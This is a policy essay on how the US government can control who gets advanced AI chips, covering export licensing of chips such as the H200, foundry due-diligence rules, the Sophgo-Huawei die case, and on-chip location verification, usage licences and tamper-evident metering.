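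The US government can pressure a large foundry by threatening to cut off its American technology, wherever its fab is. A domestic fab mainly lets agents get better evidence and act faster. They can get files without the cooperation of the company or another government, and they can hold wafers while they read them. But they need to know where to look and have the time to do it. The ion implanters went from the United States to South Korea and then to China, so agents had the legal power to stop them but didn't. BIS has 299 enforcement positions, and Kessler told Congress that its officials have more cases and leads than they can handle. He asked for 669 positions in the 2027 budget.

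### The H200's detour through the United States

A government can also gain territorial power over a foreign-made chip by requiring it to pass through one of its ports. The United States did this with Nvidia's H200, an accelerator one generation older than Blackwell. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, if they paid the government a 25% fee. The rule that followed in January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), allowed case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan had to enter the country first to qualify.

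A laboratory has to test every shipment while it is in the United States. The lab must be headquartered there and have no financial stake in the sale. It chooses a sample from the shipment and confirms the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth and capacity, and the speed of their links to other chips. The exporter must give BIS the lab's certificate before the shipment leaves.

This testing guards against a supplier that ships a stronger chip than its licence allows, but it can't show who will use the chip in China. To learn that, BIS relies on paperwork from the exporter and the buyer, including a description of the buyer's security and a list of customers in China and seven other places who will use the chips remotely.

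BIS also attached conditions on quantity. For each chip model, the total processing power that a company exports to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. The company must also certify that the exports won't take foundry capacity away from chips made for US users on a similar or more advanced process. Most of that capacity is in Taiwan, so BIS was using an American export licence to influence what TSMC's Taiwanese fabs make.

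The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications, so the government collected the 25% charge as an import duty when the chips entered the United States. Trump imposed the duty in a proclamation of 14 January, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (White House, 2026), under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

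The duty applies only to chips in two narrow performance bands. One band, which includes the H200, covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The other includes the MI325X. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies and most other domestic uses are exempt, so in practice the duty falls on chips bound for China. The proclamation does not allow drawback, the refund of duty that importers can often claim on goods they re-export.

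A company challenging the duty could argue that chips that soon leave the country again do not threaten national security as imports, and that the duty is really a licence fee. The law firm Pillsbury suggests that a company might avoid the duty without challenging it, because customs law lets some goods enter duty-free for testing if the importer re-exports them within a set time.

In one respect, Washington has more power over a chip made in Taiwan, because it can tax the chip when it enters the country. If TSMC made and packaged an H200 entirely in Arizona, there would be no import to tax, and the constitutional ban on export taxes would prevent the government from charging for the chip when it left.

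### What reached China

Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868 of them, as Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Licence records are normally confidential, but Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published these in November 2026 using his powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

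Far fewer chips were delivered than BIS had approved. None of the approved chips had shipped as of May, according to Lau and colleagues. In July, Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had begun but were "minimal", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Those deliveries were about 2% of the chips that BIS had approved by May. The total number delivered is unclear. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, according to a company statement quoted in Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

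The main obstacle was in Beijing, where China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approves each purchase separately. Regulators also directed buyers to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware calculates that one company's allowance of 100,000 chips would need about 125 megawatts. That is more than a fifth of the capacity of all Hong Kong's data centres. Nvidia was reportedly left with around 500,000 H200s, most of them built for Chinese customers.

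The case involves too few deliveries to show how well the inspections would work on hundreds of thousands of chips. But the licence condition brought foreign-made chips within reach of American officials. They can search more freely at a port than at a fab in Phoenix, because the courts let customs officers examine goods crossing the border without a warrant.

This method depends on the seller wanting a licence, so it doesn't stop a smuggler who buys servers in Singapore and never sends them to Los Angeles for testing. Nvidia had reason to accept the detour because BIS had closed the direct route. BIS could probably set the same condition for chips going to Malaysia or any other country where it requires a licence, though sellers would face extra freight costs and delays.

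Inspectors at a port also see only the finished product. They can measure an H200's performance, but they can't tell from it who else ordered wafers from the same production line. American agents can subpoena Nvidia's records of its own orders, which are in California, but they would still need access to TSMC's records to learn about its other customers' orders.

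## Can a government decide whose chips a foundry may make?

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, and found that TSMC had made the die inside. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier, when US rules changed. TSMC matched the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the Bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, then stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

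Nobody has published an exact count of the dies. Lennart Heim, then at the think tank RAND, estimated nearly three million in 2025, and other estimates go as low as about two million. John Moolenaar, the House committee chairman, wrote in August 2026 that Huawei had obtained "millions" of dies through Sophgo, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, uses two of these dies, so two million could make up to a million processors. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more, because the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the sales. BIS doesn't appear to have announced a penalty since.

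The FDPR already prohibited these sales without a licence. But TSMC apparently didn't know that the dies were for Huawei, and neither did BIS. A fab in Phoenix would probably have filled the same order. American agents could have searched the fab's files, but they would have had no reason to until someone took apart one of Huawei's Ascend processors.

### What a foundry knows about a customer's chip

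A foundry that makes a customer's chip may not know how powerful the finished processor will be. In October 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, explains why that warning sign wasn't enough. Some chips with fewer transistors still exceeded the control limits. A designer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful processor that the foundry never saw. Even when the foundry did the packaging, its contract might forbid it to study the design file, and the file doesn't readily show how the chip will perform.

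The 2025 rule therefore put the burden of proof on the foundry and its customer. A foundry must presume that any logic chip it makes on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a newer one, is a controlled data-centre chip. BIS based the test on the process and the number of transistors because the foundry knows which process it is running and can establish the transistor count with the packaging house.

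There are three ways to overcome the presumption. A designer with "approved" or "authorized" status can attest that the chip is below the control limits. If the designer has neither status, the foundry can package the chip itself and attest that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A BIS-approved packaging house can make the same attestation. The transistor limit rises in later years to up to 40 billion for chips without high-bandwidth memory. For comparison, Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a recent phone processor has about 20 billion.

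Approved designers have applied to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and passed a government review. The first list included Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Broadcom. Designers that haven't passed the review can temporarily hold authorized status instead, under conditions set out in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of European countries and other American allies. It can't be in Macau or a D:5 country, or have its ultimate parent there. It must also give the foundry information about itself to pass on to BIS. From April 2026, this status was to last only 180 days after the designer applied for approval, but BIS postponed the change until the end of the year.

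Foundries also have to complete a vetting form for their design customers and report periodically to BIS, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains. BIS can therefore learn about TSMC's customers without entering its fab in Hsinchu. The CSIS analysis, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, expresses doubt that BIS has the capacity to enforce such a complex rule. The rule also depends heavily on what the foundry can find out about its customers, and a front company with an office in Taipei and hidden Chinese owners might still pass as an authorized designer.

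### What changed in November 2026

For much of 2025 and 2026, it was unclear what a foundry had to do before supplying an unapproved designer outside China. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Tom's Hardware reports that the announcement was about the foundry rule, which seems to go too far, since BIS was still extending deadlines under that rule in April 2026. But the two rules worked together. Under the foundry rule, a die was presumed to be controlled, and the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement then stopped the foundry from sending it to an unapproved designer in, say, Malaysia. Once BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, such a shipment could apparently go ahead without a licence. Moolenaar complained about this ambiguity in his letter.

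The November 2026 rule now requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer a covered data-centre chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized, according to National Law Review.

BIS also made it harder to clear ordinary chips. Transistor counts from the foundry or packaging house no longer overcome the presumption if the designer is in, or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in, a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A Chinese company that designs television chips on a 12-nanometre process therefore needs an export licence even if it can show that they have only a few billion transistors, because Chinese designers can't get approved or authorized status.

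BIS also broadly interpreted an older control on chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says the control has always covered sales in which such a company buys indirectly. Under that interpretation, a foundry needs a licence if it knows that a Singapore designer is buying for a company in Shenzhen, even if it ships the dies only to Singapore. The foundry still has to discover the arrangement, which TSMC failed to do with Sophgo.

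TSMC responded quickly. It will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers get US licences, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). That leaves Chinese designers mostly with 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also held shipments for some designers outside China while it checked their compliance. A source told Nikkei that the delays would hurt start-ups in many Asian countries. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC hasn't confirmed the holds, and nobody has reported how many shipments they affect. The presumption was already almost two years old, so the delays probably come from losing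 the easier ways to overcome it.

The rule can also affect friendly countries such as Israel. Israel is in neither country group A:1 nor A:5, so its designers can't get authorized status. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli advanced-chip designers that BIS hasn't already approved. Israel is also in group D:4, so Israeli designers of phone or car chips may also be unable to keep relying on transistor counts, unless BIS applies the exemption Israel had under the 2023 destination rules.

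Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its Blackwell and Rubin processors in Israel by 2030, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). It may therefore be easier for an Israeli data centre to buy American accelerators than for an Israeli start-up to have its own made. The risks differ, because BIS knows Nvidia's designs and can ask Nvidia about its buyers, while a new designer may be a front like Sophgo. But BIS could check an Israeli start-up's owners individually, as it does when a company applies for approval, so the delay in getting approval matters more than the formal exclusion.

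The rule may still change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Agencies also seem to have disagreed about it. WilmerHale infers this from BIS's announcement, which credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

### One order, two fabs

Suppose a designer orders 1,000 wafers of an accelerator well above the control limits and can place the order with TSMC in Hsinchu or Phoenix. To keep the comparison simple, assume that each fab has a packaging plant next door. Four customers might place the order:

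- an approved American designer that will use the chips in its own data centre in Texas
- the same designer, for a data centre it owns in Malaysia that has no Chinese customers
- the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company
- an Israeli start-up that BIS hasn't approved

The Export Administration Regulations cover the dies made in Phoenix because they are goods of US origin, and the dies made in Hsinchu through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). The November rule repeals most of the *AI Diffusion Rule* issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but still applies the FDPR to AI chips worldwide, as the earlier rule did (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

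| Customer | Order placed in Hsinchu | Order placed in Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| American designer, Texas | FDPR applies; no licence needed | EAR applies; no licence needed because nothing leaves the country |
| American designer, Malaysia | FDPR and the Malaysia rule (§ 742.6); no licence needed if the seller reports monthly | Same rule and same reports, as an export |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | FDPR; licence needed under the Singapore rule (§ 742.6) and the rules on Chinese parents and unapproved designers (§ 744.23) | Same licence needed to export the chips; none if they stay in the US |
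| Israeli start-up | FDPR; licence needed under the rule on unapproved designers (§ 744.23) | Same licence needed to export the chips; none if they stay in the US |

For the Malaysian data centre, BIS gets the same information from either fab. The monthly reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its computing power and the quantity. BIS can therefore count these chips without a fab on American soil.

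BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that operating from Singapore doesn't exempt the Chinese subsidiary, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Export law covers less in Phoenix than in Taiwan if the chips stay in the United States. When TSMC hands dies to another company in Taiwan, the handover can count as an in-country transfer, and BIS can require a licence for it. A handover between two companies in Arizona can't count as one, because it doesn't take place in a foreign country. The export rules would therefore allow both the Israeli start-up and the Chinese subsidiary to have their chips made and packaged in Arizona and sell them to a data centre in Texas without an export licence.

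The government could also stop the Chinese subsidiary's order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary would have to comply because it is an American company, while its parent in Hsinchu falls outside the act's basic reach. The Arizona fab therefore gives the government some added control over foreign customers, but only if the president uses emergency powers.

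BIS has no say over the approved American designer's order for Texas, whichever fab makes the chips. It may have slightly more influence over an order at Hsinchu from an American start-up that is neither approved nor authorized, because the start-up could need a licence before TSMC handed its dies to a packaging house.

Taiwan's government can also restrict the Hsinchu orders under its own export law. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them. Taiwan has no rule that reaches as far as the FDPR, so it would have much less power over these sales if TSMC's fabs were elsewhere. Hosting the Hsinchu fab therefore adds more to Taiwan's control over foreign customers than hosting the Phoenix fab adds to Washington's.

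### Licensing domestic customers

The US government would need a new statute to decide which American companies may have AI chips made, because BIS would struggle to apply the Export Control Reform Act to a domestic sale, such as one from a Phoenix fab to a Texas buyer. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political significance, and choosing who may have AI chips made would surely qualify. The Defense Production Act lets the government put a favoured buyer's orders first, but it doesn't create a general licensing system for other buyers.

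Congress has set up such systems for other goods. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, companies that make or distribute opioids must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration and may supply only buyers that are registered or exempt. A chip statute could work similarly. It would define the covered chips, perhaps using the performance limits that BIS already applies to exports, and forbid a fab to deliver them to a customer without a licence. Congress would also have to decide which agency issues licences and on what grounds it may refuse one.

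A law that applied only to American fabs would be easy to avoid. Nvidia could move its Phoenix orders to Taiwan, where TSMC already makes most of its dies, and import the finished processors. Congress would therefore have to require licences for imports too, which customs officers could check at the port. The law would then cover chips made in either place, so the government wouldn't need a domestic fab to control who gets them. It would also need a provision for companies such as Intel that manufacture their own designs and so have no foundry customer to license.

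A more basic difficulty is that a foundry's customer is usually a chip designer. If the government licensed Nvidia as a customer of TSMC, Nvidia could still sell the processors to any American AI developer. A foundry licence would directly affect only AI developers that design their own chips, as Google does. To control other developers' purchases, the government would have to limit whom Nvidia may supply as a condition of its licence. It could impose the same limit without a foundry licence, since Nvidia is based in California wherever its chips are made.

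Regulating chip designers would achieve most of what a foundry licence could, because a handful of American companies design most of the accelerators that American developers use, and they know their buyers better than TSMC does. A separate import rule could cover foreign designers that sell into the United States.

Data centres are a better place than foundries to regulate how developers use computing power, because the operator knows which customers are using the chips and for how long. Congress can regulate every data centre in the country, including those full of processors that TSMC made years ago. A foundry licence can't affect those processors, so a developer that already has 100,000 of them could keep training models after the government refused its next order. But there are far more data centres than advanced foundries, and an operator could split a large training run between sites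 to stay below a threshold. Foundry controls also let the government act earlier, by stopping the chips from being made.

Foundry checks are most useful against a designer that lies about its chip or its owners. A company like Sophgo wouldn't apply for a licence under a law regulating designers, but it still needs someone to make its dies. At present, American companies have little reason to use front companies, because they can buy accelerators openly. If Congress began refusing licences to some of them, a few might try. A fab in Phoenix would then give the government an advantage, because investigators with a warrant could compare a suspect customer's paperwork with its masks and wafers without waiting for Taiwan's consent.

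## Is a tracking or control feature put into a chip by the designer or by the fab?

Checks on a foundry's customers can't stop someone from reselling chips after a lawful first sale. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. An on-chip governance feature could help to catch such cases. It is a hardware or firmware function that lets someone verify or limit a chip's location or use. (Firmware is the built-in software that starts a chip and runs its basic functions.)

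In a 2024 report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers suggested that a government could update export rules by sending new software to chips with secure hardware. In another report that year, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described chips that would need a renewable digital licence to keep working normally.

Later papers often assign the work to "chip manufacturers". *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assigns them both the firmware and the servers that location checks require, and gives Nvidia and AMD as examples, though neither company owns a fab. Whether a government needs a domestic fab to get such features depends on which parts Nvidia supplies and which parts TSMC supplies.

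### Where each part enters production

The designer has to include the circuits for a governance feature before tape-out, when the finished design goes to the fab. The feature needs a small security processor, protected memory for secret keys, and counters that record what the chip does. Nvidia and AMD already build security modules into their AI chips, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Customers want such circuits anyway, to protect their data and models.

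TSMC then prints every die from the same masks, so at this point the dies have no individual identities.

Each chip gets its serial number and keys during testing. A die contains fuses, tiny links that a test machine can change permanently to store data. The machine uses them to record the serial number, switch off faulty sections and close the access that engineers used for debugging. It may also write a private key, which lets the chip sign messages in a way nobody else can forge. Alternatively, the chip generates its own private key and the machine reads out only the matching public key, which others use to check the signatures. The designer then issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The test machine usually belongs to the foundry or a contractor, but it runs the designer's test program.

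The designer also writes the firmware and signs it with its own key. The chip runs only firmware with a valid signature, so neither TSMC nor the data centre that bought the chip can install its own version. Nvidia can install a new version years after the sale, if the owner accepts the update.

The last part is outside the chip. A server has to send the chip questions and check its replies.

| Part of the feature | When it enters | Who does the work | Who decides what it does |
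|---|---|---|---|
| Security circuits and counters | Circuit design | Designer | Designer |
| Masks and wafers | Fabrication | Foundry | Designer |
| Fuses and unique keys | Wafer test or final test | Foundry or test contractor | Designer |
| Firmware | Before sale and in later updates | Designer | Designer |
| Server that checks replies | After installation | Designer, government or contractor | Whoever runs the server |

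### Location verification by timed replies

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. Signals on the internet travel at no more than about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The reply therefore sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server:

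maximum distance (km) = round-trip time (milliseconds) ÷ 2 × 200

IAPS works through an example with real delays between data centres. A Japanese company says its chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest server is in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, the signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka and can't be in China. If the company has secretly resold it to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds each way. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka, an area that includes most of China, so the regulator has reason to investigate.

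The slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is in China. Internet traffic often takes detours. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A fast reply is much better evidence, because no signal can travel faster than light. But a smuggler might find a link that is faster than optical fibre, such as a laser connection through satellites. To allow for that, the regulator would have to base its calculation on the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond. The distance limit for the chip in Tokyo would then grow to about 1,400 km, and the regulator could no longer rule out north-eastern China.

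More servers give a more precise location. An unsigned design note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites a 2022 study by Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz that used 80 servers to locate devices in Europe to within about 100 km. Methods this precise usually rely on typical delays instead of the physical limit, so an unusually fast private line could make a chip seem closer than it is. FAI's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill that would require location checks on exported chips, argues that faking the location of a few chips may be feasible, but a large smuggled data centre would have to do it for thousands.

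This feature needs no new silicon, at least in a basic form. Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia's version is optional software that measures delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. The company planned it for Blackwell and was looking at ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere chips, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

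Nvidia now calls this tool Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors. But it doesn't send data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled stock by itself, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily. A smuggler can leave the software off. A missing reply is suspicious only if someone keeps a register of which chips should be replying, and chips with honest owners also can't reply while in a crate or a warehouse.

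People in the industry disagree about how ready the technology is. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could comply with the bill, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026.

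The method also depends on the private key staying secret. If someone extracts it, a decoy in Malaysia can impersonate a chip in Shanghai. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute explains in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Nvidia keeps the key on the die, where it is very hard to extract. A well-equipped attacker with the chip in a laboratory might still extract the key.

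In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested a way to identify chips without keys. Their program makes a chip's processing units race to update a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences affect the order in which the units finish, and this order is the chip's fingerprint. They recorded fingerprints for 24 rented Nvidia H200s, then tried to recognise the same chips from new runs. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

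These tests measured a chip's identity but not its location, and combining the two measurements will be difficult. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of only 1%, or 29 milliseconds, could hide 2,900 km of distance. Tee and Happel also have not yet established whether the fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages or its temperature changes.

### Usage licences that expire

A location check can show that a chip is missing, but the chip keeps working. A usage licence, a digital message that permits one chip to do a set amount of work, can stop the chip from working. It is unrelated to an export licence.

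O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe the RAND scheme in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A regulator, or a company acting for it, signs a licence with its private key. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner can't alter, then works normally while a meter counts its activity. When the meter reaches the limit, the chip slows down or stops until the owner supplies a new licence. Licences can carry a number so the chip can reject one it has already used.

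A licence for 12 billion trillion 8-bit operations would last an Nvidia B200 about 30 days at full speed, or 60 days at half speed. The owner can deliver the licence as a file, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. A smuggled chip's licence would therefore run out even if nobody knew where the chip was.

Intel already sells something similar with its On Demand service, which makes customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor. But a government's adversary would put far more effort into breaking the lock than a customer trying to avoid paying Intel, because the adversary might gain a data centre full of AI chips.

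Researchers differ on whether licences could work on existing chips. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a minimal version that a designer could deliver as a firmware update within a year, if the chips have some fairly common security features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the H100 appears to have some protection against reinstalling older firmware, but that it is probably too weak, so a government might need new chips. An update also restricts only chips whose owners install it, and smugglers have no reason to do so.

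A stronger version certainly needs new silicon. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each checking separately for permission, so that an attacker couldn't unlock the whole chip by defeating one part.

Stopping chips remotely creates a danger that location checks don't. Anyone who holds or steals the licensing key could shut down a hospital's or an ally's computers. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress makes this distinction in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, saying that the power to shut down chips could create new vulnerabilities. One remedy is to require signatures from several parties, so that none can act alone.

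### Tamper-evident metering

A meter can also report a chip's activity without limiting it. The chip keeps a running total, signs it with its private key and sends it to a regulator. The regulator compares the totals from all of a developer's chips with the training runs the developer has declared. "Tamper-evident" means an owner who alters the device leaves a trace an inspector can find.

According to O'Gara and colleagues, Petrie prefers to count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. They are easy to count and hard to falsify. A regulator can use the count to calculate how long the chip has been running and the most work it could have done. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. About 8,600 B200s would need 30 days at full speed to do that much 8-bit work, so a lower total cycle count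 across a developer's B200s would show that it hadn't reached the threshold on them.

The total doesn't show what the work was for, because a chip that trains a model can run for as many cycles as one that answers customers' questions. Counting the data a chip exchanges with other chips would help, since large training runs spread the work over many chips, but running a large model for customers also spreads the work this way.

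Modern processors already track many of these quantities. A designer could probably have existing chips sign and report them through new firmware, though this would have the same weaknesses as a licence installed through firmware. Stronger protection needs new hardware, but not necessarily a new AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds the AI chip, its memory and a separate "guarantee processor" that can read everything going in or out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both hardware built into the accelerator and hardware added to it afterwards. If the hardware is added afterwards, the fab that made the AI chip contributes nothing to the feature. The guarantee processor would need a trustworthy manufacturer, but it could probably be made with an older process,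 which more countries have.

A government can also take measurements from outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes devices that record random samples of the data passing between parts of a computing cluster, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes gathering evidence of computer use from a cluster's traffic. These methods work with chips already in use, but inspectors need access to the data centre.

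### Why a fab can't add the feature itself

If the US government ordered TSMC's Arizona subsidiary to add a licence lock to a customer's finished design, its engineers would first have to work out which parts of the chip to connect to the lock. This is because TSMC receives a layout, the shapes of billions of transistors and the wires between them, but not usually the description from which the designer produced it.

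They would also need space. Designers pack an accelerator tightly, and signals have to cross it within a fraction of a billionth of a second. Moving one block to make room for another lengthens some wires, which can make signals arrive late and cause errors elsewhere. TSMC would then have to check the whole chip again without the designer's tests. Such checks may take 80% of the effort of designing a chip, according to *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026). Even with this checking, the share of designs that work the first time is at its lowest since 2004. If the attempt failed, TSMC would lose a set of masks and months of production.

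Even a working lock would need firmware, and the chip accepts only firmware that the designer has signed. TSMC could build a circuit that needs no firmware, but it would be crude. A fab could more easily sabotage a customer's chip than add a dependable feature to it.

A fab can add an identifying mark more easily. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) mentions engraving a unique number on each die during normal wafer production. Such a number doesn't reveal where a chip is. It could have helped TSMC trace the dies inside Huawei's Ascend processors to individual wafers, but only after someone had taken the processors apart.

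### When a fab on home soil helps

If the designer cooperates, a government can get features such as overseas tracking without a domestic fab, and having one wouldn't extend them to more chips. The overseas tracking that Nvidia announced in November 2026 covers chips made mostly in Taiwan, and Nvidia can require it because it controls the software and the terms of sale.

Taiwan has the fabs, but it can't sign Nvidia's firmware or order engineers in California to change a circuit. China has power over both the designer and the fab when SMIC makes chips for Huawei.

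A domestic fab is more useful when the designer is foreign or refuses to cooperate. The government could forbid the fab to make a chip until the designer adds the feature. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes this kind of control, with inspections to confirm that fabs make only authorised designs. The designer would still have to engineer the feature, and it could avoid the requirement by ordering from a fab in Taiwan. American export rules could prevent that only for sales that need a licence.

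An unwilling designer would also keep the key that signs its firmware. It could add the feature, pass inspection and turn the feature off a year later with an update. To prevent this, the government would need the chip to reject firmware that doesn't carry both its signature and the designer's. Someone would then have to make sure the right public key goes into every chip.

#### Supervised key installation

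An inspector can watch this at the test machine. If the machine writes private keys into the chips, the inspector must make sure nobody keeps a copy, because a copy would let a decoy impersonate the chip. If each chip generates its own key, the inspector checks that every certificate belongs to a real die and that the number of certificates matches the number of good dies. In both cases, the machine should close debugging access before the chips leave. The inspector could also record fingerprints of the kind Tee and Happel tested, since these are useful only if someone trustworthy takes them before the sale.

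Infineon, a German chipmaker, already installs a key in its chips at the factory so that customers can confirm their origin. In 2020 it studied the cost of doing the final programming and testing for location tracking in isolated secure rooms at a contractor's plant. Erik Wood of Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering that this would have raised the price of a $2 chip to $5, and that the company decided against it. An AI accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so even a much larger added cost would hardly affect its price.

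Congress could give American inspectors a legal right to watch the work in Arizona, but to watch the same work in Taiwan they would need the consent of Taiwan's government. A fab in Arizona therefore extends the U.S. government's reach, provided that the keys are put into the chips there and not at a packaging site abroad.

#### Checking silicon against the design

The government may also want to check that the chip contains the circuits it approved and no hidden way around them. Inspectors can start by comparing the approved file with the data TSMC used to make the masks. The two won't match exactly, because a foundry adjusts the shapes so that they print correctly. Inspectors therefore need TSMC's help to tell normal adjustments from suspicious ones. They can then take dies from the production line, remove the layers one at a time and compare images of each layer with the layout. This destroys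 the dies, so they can check only a sample.

Running a finished chip is a poor way to find a hidden circuit, because engineers can't observe most of its internal signals, as they can in a simulated design. A circuit that waits for a rare command could pass every ordinary test. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip industry's trade association SEMI, recommends digital signatures that link the design file, the production records and the finished chip. These signatures make it harder to substitute a different file or chip, but they can't reveal a flaw already in the approved design.

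*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available methods and concludes that none gives enough protection alone. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the most important chips, and having neutral organisations carry out the checks. Neutrality also matters to foreign buyers. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether tracking features could serve as back doors, and buyers there might trust a chip even less if American officials had supervised its production.

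A government can do some of this checking without a domestic fab. TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei processor by examining only the finished product. But a dishonest designer could submit good samples for inspection and sell different chips. An inspector with a legal right to enter the fab can choose dies at random from any wafer and compare the masks in use with the approved file.

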